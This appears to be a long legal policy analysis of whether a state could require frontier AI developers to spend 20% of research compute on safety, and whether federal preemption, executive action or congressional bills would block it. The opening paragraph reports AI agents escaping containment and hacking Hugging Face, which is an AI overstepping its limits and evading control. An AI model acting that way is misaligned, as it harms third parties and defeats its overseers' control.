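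In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California decided that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Wiener thinks the state should have kept his broader original bill. The episode is a good reason to lower the disclosure threshold, but it doesn't show that more safety research would have prevented the escape.

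Jerry McNerney, another California state senator, compares the patchwork of AI laws to state emissions rules. An emissions standard limits what a car may emit, and the state can check the result by testing a car. Meeting the standard may take a great deal of research, but the carmaker decides how much and what kind. A research floor is unusual because it sets the amount of research but not what the research must achieve, and regulators usually prefer to set the result where they can measure it.

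Supporters' best argument for going beyond required disclosure to required research is that frontier AI developers often can't show that their models are safe. A state may keep a dangerous product off its market, and it may require the maker to show that the product is safe before selling it. If nobody yet knows how to test a very capable model reliably, the maker can't meet that requirement without research, so the state may require the research too. Trout gives some support for the premise that reliable tests don't exist yet. He wrote in 2025 that the science of testing models for dangerous capabilities was no more than a year old, and that the study of how to control untrustworthy models was newer still.

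This argument supports a duty to do as much research as it takes to show that a model is safe, not a duty to spend a fixed share of compute. Under the floor, a company that doubled its capability research would have to double its safety research, even if its existing tests worked well on the new models. A company with a small budget and an alarming model could meet the floor and still know too little to release it. To defend 20% in particular, a legislature would need evidence that the safety research a developer needs grows roughly in line with its capability research, or would have to argue that a fixed share, though crude, is better than a more precise rule that auditors couldn't check.

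## The case that AI development belongs to Congress

Opponents of state AI laws would object to a minimum for safety research even if a legislature had good evidence for setting it at 20%. They think a state is the wrong government to decide how companies develop AI, because a company builds each model once and offers it everywhere. Some believe the Constitution already denies states this power, while others accept that states have it and want Congress to take it away.

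### Building models and using them

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in light regulation. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written by the firm's head of AI policy and its chief legal officer, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and leave states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. On this view, New York could properly impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, but it should not have passed the original RAISE Act, which told developers how to manage the risks of their models.

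The argument depends on who is affected by a law. If a swindler in Albany uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner in Buffalo, New York can punish the fraud without affecting anyone in Ohio. But if New York requires a developer to change how it trains its model, people in Ohio get the changed model too. In *Who Regulates AI*, a16z cautiously concludes that states that set rules for building models "risk exceeding their constitutional authority".

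The Trump administration takes much the same position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. A House draft bill, reported in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), would override state laws on AI development for three years.

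A minimum safety research requirement would fall on the development side of any such line. It would govern how a developer uses its chips, often before any customer sees the result, and it would apply even to developers whose models had never harmed anyone.

### The patchwork and the race with China

The policy argument against state laws is that companies need one set of rules. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of December 2025, President Trump warned that 50 regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also said the country was in a race with its adversaries. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* quotes him as saying that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

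The point about start-ups barely applies to the illustrative floor, which exempts small companies. Frontier developers also face a smaller patchwork than the number of AI bills suggests. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Adam Thierer, in an article published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, count more than 1,200 state AI laws proposed in 2025 and more than 180 that passed. But only three states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and all three follow the same template.

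Minimums set by several states could still cause problems. Suppose two states each required 20% but defined safety research so differently that no project counted in both. A developer would have to spend 40%, and five such states would require its whole research budget. A state that wanted faster progress could cap safety research at 10%, and no developer could comply with both that cap and a 20% minimum. It is hard to explain why California could set a minimum but Texas could not set a maximum. States could reduce the problem by recognising one another's minimums, but only Congress could guarantee a single standard.

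How much a safety research minimum would slow US developers in the race with China depends partly on how fast their compute grows. A developer that raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 20% without buying more chips would have about 15% less compute for capability research (80 / 94 ≈ 0.85). If its total research compute doubled every year, its capability research would be a little under three months behind where it would otherwise have been, measured by compute. The real delay could be shorter, since some safety research also makes models more useful.

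Whether three months is too long depends on how close Chinese developers are and how dangerous the new models have become. Thierer (2025) argues in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge such matters. This is a good reason to prefer a federal decision about the share, but a weaker reason to block a state's decision while the federal government has made none.

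### Why AI may differ from pork

States rely heavily on the *Pork Producers* decision, but Perault and Ramaswamy stress that the pig farmers in that case could choose to change all their farms, raise some pigs separately for California, or stop selling there.

AI developers have fewer choices than pork producers. In *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Frazier (2025) told Congress that "a pig is a pig", but a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another. A training run can last for months, and no laboratory can afford 50 of them. In their R Street article, Frazier and Thierer compare a small change in training to using salt instead of sugar in cookies. They also cite a 1981 decision against Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, arguing that Iowa had regulated each truck separately when it was part of a national network.

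*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay on the Texas Law Review's website, argues that the pork decision supports letting a state regulate internet speech that originates elsewhere, even when doing so significantly burdens other states. But that argument also relies on locating users, so it does not support a state minimum for safety research.

The point about 50 training runs doesn't apply very well to a minimum for safety research. A developer could meet a 20% minimum with one training run and one model for the whole country, because the minimum doesn't prescribe what goes into the model. But a developer would not have the farmers' option of separate production, because it has only one research programme.

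Leaving the state may not work either. Some developers publish their models' weights, the files that anyone can download to run the models. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that these developers cannot keep other people from using the models in a particular state. A legislature could solve this by applying the market-state version only to developers that sell or operate their models in the state themselves.

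A floor would also let one state's voters set a research budget for the whole country. Frazier told Congress that Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the Founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. California has about 12% of the population today. Its floor would shape products used nationwide, but the other 88% of Americans could not vote out the legislators who set it.

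However, states sometimes govern national companies. Most of the largest American companies follow Delaware's corporate law, wherever their workers and customers live. They chose to incorporate in Delaware, which makes the arrangement easier to accept than a market-state floor. A home-state floor is closer to the Delaware example, because a developer chooses where to put its laboratory.

Frazier is especially critical of state legislators who claim to be protecting the whole country because Congress won't. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he calls this a "state savior complex" and treats the claim as an admission that they mean to regulate beyond their borders. His example is a statement by the RAISE Act's sponsor that the bill would keep everyone in the "city, state, country, and world safe". A legislature that wanted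 its research minimum to survive a legal challenge would do better to justify it by the dangers to its own residents.

### The obstruction doctrine

Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, turned these objections into a constitutional test. His paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claims that courts have struck down state laws on this basis for more than a century without naming the principle. Under the doctrine, a state may burden the national market to some extent but may not obstruct it. A law is an obstruction if it does any of the following:

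1. It closes off access to a national market.
2. It fragments a subject that needs one national rule.
3. It hinders an established federal effort.

Frazier finds all three ideas in *Buck v. Kuykendall*, a 1925 Supreme Court case. Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, concluded that Washington's main purpose was to prevent competition, not to protect the road or its users. He objected that the state was choosing who could use the highway instead of regulating how they used it. He also considered whether interstate competition was adequate to be a federal question, and found that the refusal defeated the purpose of federal spending on highways.

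Frazier then cites later cases for each part of the test. For market access, he cites a 1976 decision against Mississippi, which had found nothing wrong with a Louisiana plant's milk but kept it out because Louisiana had not signed an agreement to accept Mississippi's milk.

His main case on uniformity is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona penalised railroads for running trains with more than 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, although freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Congress had considered the subject and passed no limit. The Court struck down Arizona's law anyway, because it thought train length, if regulated at all, needed a national rule.

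Frazier illustrates federal efforts with the Iowa truck case and a similar 1978 case from Wisconsin. Truckers crossing Wisconsin had to split their double trailers at the border and hire a second driver, and some went around the state instead. In both cases Frazier traces the federal interest to decades of investment in roads, without relying on any particular statute.

The uniformity test is the biggest threat to a floor. Frazier thinks the RAISE Act fails it because frontier model development needs national rules, and without them the strictest state would govern everyone. A floor would go further than the act, which doesn't regulate companies' research budgets. A floor could also fail the test for federal efforts, since Frazier counts deliberate federal restraint as well as federal spending. A court that agreed could treat the federal government's light regulation of AI as a national policy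 that the floor hinders.

The market access test seems too broad as Frazier applies it. He would have used it against SB 1047 because the bill made access to California's market depend on following California's rules. California's pork law did that too, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

No court appears to have adopted the obstruction doctrine. Frazier acknowledges in a summary for the Cato Institute that "no single source endorses this as a formal doctrine", and he concedes in his paper that each part rests on a handful of cases. *Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case, so the doctrine may share the weaknesses that the pork decision exposed. Frazier answers that the justices doubted only whether courts can weigh a state's moral preferences against economic costs, and that they left the principles of access and uniformity untouched.

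Even if he is right about that, his cases are less helpful against a law with real safety benefits. In *Southern Pacific*, the Court concluded that shorter trains did little or nothing for safety. The lead opinion in the Iowa case called the state's safety interest "illusory" and accepted that some burdens from state safety rules "must be tolerated" where Congress has set no standard. Those cases also concerned trains and trucks. Frazier regards the internet and the power grid as their modern equivalents, but a company's research budget is much less like them because it doesn't carry goods or data across the country.

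### The constitutional text and the silence of Congress

The Commerce Clause does not distinguish between building a product and using it. The Supreme Court once treated production separately, but its rule favored the states over Congress. In 1895 it held that manufacturing was not commerce, which left factories mostly to the states and trade across state borders to Congress. The Court had abandoned that view by 1941, and Congress can now regulate both manufacturing and interstate trade.

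The line is also blurry in practice. If a Texas jury makes a developer pay for harm caused by a defective model, the developer will probably fix the model for everyone. The verdict would come from the kind of general law the White House wants states to keep, yet it would change how the company builds its product. A minimum research requirement is easier to classify, but a court would still need a constitutional reason to treat development differently.

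Perault and Ramaswamy are right that states gain no power when Congress fails to act. But states keep the power they already have, so opponents of a minimum research requirement must still show that it violates an existing constitutional limit.

Congress's silence is also poor evidence that it wants AI left unregulated. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, although that vote didn't endorse any state law. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that Congress has little capacity to notice and correct states that benefit themselves by harming others. This supports letting courts intervene, but it also means that Congress often fails to act because it lacks capacity, not because it has chosen not to.

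Frazier accepts that striking down a state law may leave no rule in place, and he thinks the Constitution tolerates that result. For supporters of a minimum research requirement, the main drawback of his position is that a court could decide that only Congress may require safety research, and Congress might never do so.

### Whether states lack the power or should not use it

Frazier makes the broadest claim of federal power. He told Congress that, because of national security and economic threats, regulating frontier models falls "squarely and exclusively" to the federal government. If he is right, a court should strike down a state's research minimum now, whatever percentage it sets and however good the evidence for it.

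The lawyers at a16z make the narrower claim that particular state laws may fail under existing doctrine. *The Evidence Gap* concedes that states rarely design AI laws to discriminate against outsiders, so the remaining objections are that the laws regulate out-of-state conduct or impose excessive burdens. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, a lawyer on the firm's podcast says that the force of the limit on regulating out-of-state conduct has been "a source of debate" since the pork decision.

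Other critics of state laws expect less from the courts, which can find a law constitutional even if it is bad for the country. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) objects that states are imposing their preferences on the national economy, but describes "a clear trend of judicial reticence" about stopping them.

Thierer's testimony is mostly about what Congress should do. He thinks some state AI laws may be unconstitutional, but he doesn't want Congress to wait for courts to identify them. He asks Congress to expressly override state rules for frontier laboratories, and recommends the distinction between development and use as a "useful way" to divide the work. A statute would add less if the Constitution already made that distinction, though it could still spare companies years of litigation.

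Under Thierer's approach, a state's minimum research requirement that violated no existing constitutional limit would stand until Congress overrode it. Congress could also leave it in place, since he would allow exceptions for some state rules on development.

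## Whether the president and federal agencies can block a state floor without Congress

President Trump acted against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to sue states over these laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and deny some broadband money to the states that passed them. It also directed two regulatory commissions to consider overriding state rules and asked presidential advisers to draft legislation. Each instruction relies on a different legal power, and most of those powers don't extend to a company's research budget.

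### The order by itself

An executive order can't override state law on its own. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, so a president needs authority from one of them to displace state law. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican citizens on death row, because an international court had ruled that the United States must. Texas refused to reopen the case of one of them, José Medellín, because its rules barred his late claim. The Supreme Court sided with Texas six to three in 2008, because neither an act of Congress nor a treaty enforceable in American courts had given Bush the power he claimed.

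Executive orders override state law when the president has the necessary authority. In 1974 the Court threw out libel verdicts that letter carriers in Virginia had won against a postal union for calling them scabs. It relied on an executive order about labour relations in the federal workforce. But the president was managing the government's own employees in that case, and he has no similar power to manage a private company's research.

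Nothing in the White House order contradicts this. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Its stated purpose is to curb state laws until a national standard exists. If California enacted the illustrative floor, a developer that missed the 20% minimum could not defend itself by citing the order.

### Lawsuits against states

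The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), directs it only to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. An October 2026 memo merged the unit into a new Super Intelligence Task Force that also pursues foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters who use AI, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026).

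The federal government can sue states, and in 2012 it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the disputed parts of an Arizona immigration law. But a court won't strike down a state law just because it conflicts with a president's policy, so the department would have to show that the floor violates a federal statute, a federal regulation or the Constitution. No federal statute or regulation says how developers must divide their research compute. The department's most serious claim would therefore be that the floor violates the dormant Commerce Clause, and it would have the same arguments as any developer making that claim.

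In 2024, Colorado passed a law that required developers and users of AI systems for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This was the department's first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

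The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment in two ways. It required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, which the department said compelled them to discriminate. It also exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The case stalled before a judge could rule on that argument. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to stop enforcing the law the same day the department moved to intervene, and that the federal court's chief judge approved both the intervention and the pause within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until 14 days after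 a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction.

The parties had told the court that legislators might replace the law, and on May 14 Colorado did so. *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026) reports that the new statute takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that in October the lawsuit was continuing, enforcement remained suspended, and the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on rules for the new statute. Colorado gave up its original law without losing in court, though it is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

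The equal protection theory would not work against a floor. Courts are strict with laws that treat people differently by race or sex, but the illustrative floor distinguishes companies by their revenue and the size of the models they have trained. Courts uphold that kind of law if the legislature could have had any rational reason for the distinction. Here, the legislature could reason that the largest developers have most of the compute and build the most capable models.

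The department could still raise this theory if a state's definition of safety research included work on reducing racial disparities in a model's outputs. It could argue that the state was rewarding the conduct it had objected to in Colorado. Limiting the definition to research on catastrophic risks would avoid the problem.

The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. Some members of Congress have asked the administration to target frontier AI laws. S&P Global reports that Representatives Evans and Langworthy wrote a letter objecting to the RAISE Act because its broad reach makes New York a "de facto national regulator". Their objection would be stronger against a market-state floor, which would govern all of a developer's research.

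Developers can also sue without federal help. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues write in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Colorado intervention could encourage challenges to other state AI laws. But in September 2026 a federal judge refused xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing, and because it had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A developer that wanted to block a floor would do well to sue as soon as the governor signed it.

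### The Commerce Department's list and the broadband money

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify onerous laws that conflict with the president's policy, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. In May the Commerce Department still had not said which laws it considered onerous, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026), a repost of a Broadband Breakfast story. The department does not appear to have published a list since.

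Listing a law would not invalidate it, because the evaluation is only the department's opinion. The instruction covers "existing" laws, so the department would have to update its evaluation to include a floor that a state enacted later. The task force could sue over a law even if it were not listed.

The list matters mainly because it affects which states can receive federal broadband money. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, changed its rules in 2025 to favour cheaper connections. This left about $21 billion that states had expected to use for related purposes. Under the order, states with onerous AI laws cannot receive that money, "to the maximum extent allowed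 by Federal law".

NTIA has not yet explained how that would work. It was supposed to issue guidance in March but postponed it to review comments from the states and others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). A later notice let states spend a small part of the money on more connections. POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, a post on a broadband consultant's blog, calls the notice a delaying tactic that leaves most of the $21 billion untouched.

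Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting at the end of September. By then, senators of both parties were pressing the Commerce Department, which had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for releasing guidance, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

Whether the administration could lawfully deny the money depends on the limits that the Supreme Court has placed on federal grant conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. It set out several requirements:

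1. The spending must serve the general welfare.
2. Congress must state the condition clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to.
3. The condition must relate to the purpose of the money.
4. The condition must not require a state to violate the Constitution.
5. The pressure on the state must not amount to compulsion.

The states' weakest argument here would be that the threat of losing the money compels them to comply. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, more than 10% of a typical state's budget, if they refused to expand the programme. South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget. The leftover broadband money is much closer in scale to what South Dakota risked than to Medicaid. POTs and PANs puts Texas's amount at $2.04 billion, well under 1% of what the state spends over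 two years.

The states have better arguments about notice and authority. They joined the programme years before anyone mentioned AI laws, and in *NFIB* the Supreme Court also objected to surprising states with conditions after they had accepted federal money. Congress did not write this condition either. The statute lets NTIA approve further uses of the money that serve the programme's goals, but that power covers what states buy, not their AI laws. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from San Francisco over its immigration policies, because Congress had not authorised the condition.

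The link between broadband and a research minimum is also weak. The administration's theory is that AI applications increase demand for fast internet connections, so state laws that hold back AI make the networks less valuable. As POTs and PANs points out, that reasoning would let NTIA withhold money from a state for regulating any online service that uses a lot of data. A research minimum has even less to do with broadband, because it regulates experiments inside a developer's data centres and doesn't require changes to the products that reach people's homes.

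A threat can work even if a court would eventually reject it. Louisiana halted AI bills in 2026 after the White House warned that they could cost the state the broadband money it stood to receive, about $856 million. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that other states were regulating AI more six months after the order than before it. New York finished amending the RAISE Act in March, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

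The threat would probably deter a small state more than California. Vermont would risk its whole share of the money for a floor whose benefits would go almost entirely to people elsewhere. California has far more residents to protect, and its attorney general has already sponsored Becker's bill to cap self-improvement research.

The order could also put other money at risk, because it tells agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to all their discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. California could enact a floor and then end up negotiating with several agencies over whether to suspend it. Each agency would still need authority to impose the condition from the statute behind its grant.

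### The communications and trade commissions

The order also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. His 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. In December 2025, 22 states and the District of Columbia asked the FCC not to preempt state AI laws. Arizona, Tennessee and Utah were among them, according to POTs and PANs.

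An FCC regulation, unlike an executive order on its own, can override state law, but only on subjects Congress has placed under the commission's authority. That authority covers communications by wire and radio, which do not include training an AI model. The FCC also lost a closely related case in 2019, after it gave up most of its power to regulate how internet providers treat traffic and then tried to stop states from regulating it. A federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state regulation in an area where it had no power to regulate.

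Even a valid federal disclosure standard would not displace the main duty in the illustrative floor, which is to spend 20% of research compute on safety. The standard might replace the annual certificate with a federal report, or forbid states from requiring their own. The 20% requirement would be harder to enforce if the state could not require developers to report their compute.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and proposed a policy statement. The order told the commission's chairman to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The proposal came in July 2026, almost four months late, and the commission took public comments until the end of that month.

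The FTC reasons that customers expect an AI system to pursue accuracy and the goals they give it, so a company that secretly steers the system towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. In the commission's view, a state law doesn't excuse the deception. The FTC used Colorado's law as its example and argued that federal law impliedly preempts such a law to the extent that the two conflict.

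A safety research minimum does not create that conflict. A developer can use a fifth of its research compute to study why models deceive their testers without misleading customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the commission might also challenge state laws that merely push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose. But a floor would let the developer decide whether to use the results of its safety research, and the developer could tell customers about any change it made as a result, such as having its models refuse more requests.

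The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the statement exceeds the commission's authority and cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. A 2009 Supreme Court decision gives the second point good support. The Court let a Vermont woman keep damages from a drug maker over an inadequate warning label. The Food and Drug Administration had declared in the introduction to a regulation that federal law overrode such claims, but the Court gave that declaration no weight. A policy statement is similar to that introduction because it explains how an agency reads the law without adding to it.

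### The recommendation to Congress

The order's last measure was a request for legislation, which led to the White House framework of March 2026. The president may recommend any bill, but it has no effect on state law until Congress passes it.

The order directed the drafters not to propose overriding lawful state rules on a few subjects, including "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A supporter of a floor might argue that a minimum share of research compute falls within that exception. The argument is weak because the phrase appears next to an exclusion for general permitting reforms and seems to be about where companies build data centres and how they power them. The exception is also only an instruction to the drafters and gives states no rights.

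### Foreign affairs and national security

The administration describes AI development as a race with China, so it could argue that a state floor interferes with foreign policy. The best precedent for this argument is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the policies it or its affiliates sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect unpaid claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would compensate victims, and he favoured voluntary settlements by insurers. The Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four, although no statute or agreement expressly overrode it.

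California's law resembles a market-state floor more closely than it first appears. The state was using access to its market to make companies do something about business conducted far away. Justice David Souter wrote for the majority that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves".

But *Garamendi* depended on agreements with foreign governments, which presidents have used to settle claims against other countries since the 18th century. No agreement with China or any other country covers how American developers divide their research compute. The administration has only a general goal of staying ahead. In *Medellín*, the Court described *Garamendi* and similar decisions as covering a narrow set of circumstances involving the settlement of claims. The *Garamendi* majority also considered California's interest weak, whereas a state has a strong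 and traditional interest in protecting residents from dangerous products.

An actual agreement could change this. Suppose the president agreed with China on how much compute each country's developers could use for capability research, and promised that American companies would face no stricter limit. A 20% safety minimum might then undermine the agreement, and *Garamendi* would be much more useful to a developer challenging the minimum.

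The president can use national security to block a state floor more directly only where Congress has authorised it. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has renewed many times, has let presidents require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work, and it protects companies from penalties for obeying. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and a valid defence order takes 85 of them for military capability research. The developer can't give safety the required 20 from the 15 that remain, so the federal order would prevail. If the order took 60, the developer could obey both the order and the floor. An order that conflicted with the floor would excuse only the company that received it, and only for as long as that company couldn't obey both.

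### The White House Accord

Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, firms should have strict internal controls to keep their technology working as planned, and find and fix problems quickly, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). According to Reuters, the White House announced on December 3 that the six companies that signed the accord would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

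The accord cannot preempt a state floor because it is not federal law. Opponents could cite Souter's remark about kid gloves in *Garamendi* and argue that the president has again chosen cooperation where a state wants compulsion. But the voluntary approach in that case was part of a settlement with a foreign government. The accord is an arrangement with American companies about their conduct at home, which gives the president no extra power over the states. A developer could also comply with both the accord and a state floor, since the accord sets no share for safety research and its published commitments would not stop a company from spending 20%.

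The accord does have some influence on companies. The Justice Department's December guidance for prosecutors draws on its standards for internal controls, so a developer under criminal investigation would have reason to show that it had followed them. The department also repeated that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment, which makes it harder for the administration to claim field preemption.

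The accord's auditors could make a floor easier to administer. If they examined how developers spend their research compute, a state could ask for the same records instead of building an audit system from scratch. But the companies' existing commitments don't require the auditors to measure safety research, so a state would have to impose that duty itself or persuade the White House to add it.

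## Which bills in Congress would override a state floor

Congress can override state AI laws by statute, which the president cannot do by executive order. Its members have written several measures to do so since 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026. The broader ones would block the whole illustrative floor. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill now before the House, would probably block the annual certificate but leave the duty to spend 20% in force.

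### The moratorium of 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill 215 to 214. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models" that had entered interstate commerce. It exempted laws that eased the use of AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology.

Those words would have covered the illustrative floor, since it limits capability research to four times safety research and applies only to AI developers. A state could have argued that experimental models inside a laboratory have not entered interstate commerce. But developers run those experiments to improve models they sell across the country, so a court would probably have rejected this argument. Because the provision barred only enforcement, a state could have passed a floor and waited until 2035 to enforce it.

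A budget bill can pass the Senate without the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate, but each of its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the moratorium to tie it to the BEAD broadband programme. The new version added $500 million to the programme, and a state that took a share would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

A state that wanted a floor could have refused its share of the $500 million. If the money had been divided in the same proportions as the programme's original funding, California would have given up about $22 million. Senator Maria Cantwell and other critics warned that the wording might also put earlier grants at risk, which totalled about $1.86 billion for California.

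At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. Their compromise would also have protected some state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, but not a safety research floor. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and forced the vote that removed the moratorium by 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

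Supporters tried again that autumn with the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the bill, but negotiators left it out in early December. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws a few days later.

### The Great American AI Act

The 2026 bills would set federal rules in exchange for limiting state power. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire federally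 licensed auditors.

In return, states would have lost their power over AI development for three years. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), forbids states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* uses slightly different wording, describing the affected laws as those "specifically targeting the development of AI models". Unlike the moratorium, section 121 would have stopped a state from passing a floor to enforce later.

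The draft defines development as whatever a developer does, or directs others to do, to a model before deployment, including training and testing. A supporter of a floor would have a weak argument that a minimum share of compute regulates a company's budget and not what it does to any model, because the company could meet the floor only by changing how much compute goes to experiments on unreleased models.

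In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, argues that clever drafting would probably not protect a state floor from being overridden. He notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as they have with similar phrases, and to override any law that developers can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

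His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California had prohibited slaughterhouses from processing pigs that could not walk and had banned the sale of their meat. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban along with the rest, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by framing it as a ban on selling meat. The market-state version of a floor would similarly make access to a state's customers depend on what happens in a laboratory, so the draft would have blocked it as surely as the home-state version.

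A different minimum, one that applied only to released models, might have survived, because the draft preserves state laws on activities that take place "upon or after the deployment" of a model. A state could have required developers to study their released models with an amount of compute tied to how much those models are used. In Gan's model, the developer uses 45% of its compute to serve customers. If it had to use a tenth as much to study released models, that would be 4.5% of its total compute, and it could comply without cutting its capability research. But the requirement would not cover unreleased models, which are often a developer's most capable.

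### What the FRONTIER Act displaces

On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). The Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no expiry date.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" with respect to three subjects:

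1. A developer's disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, including its "policies, procedures, frameworks, or practices" for reducing them.
2. Audits or other checks of a developer's risk management by anyone outside the company.
3. A developer's reports to government about safety incidents and similar events.

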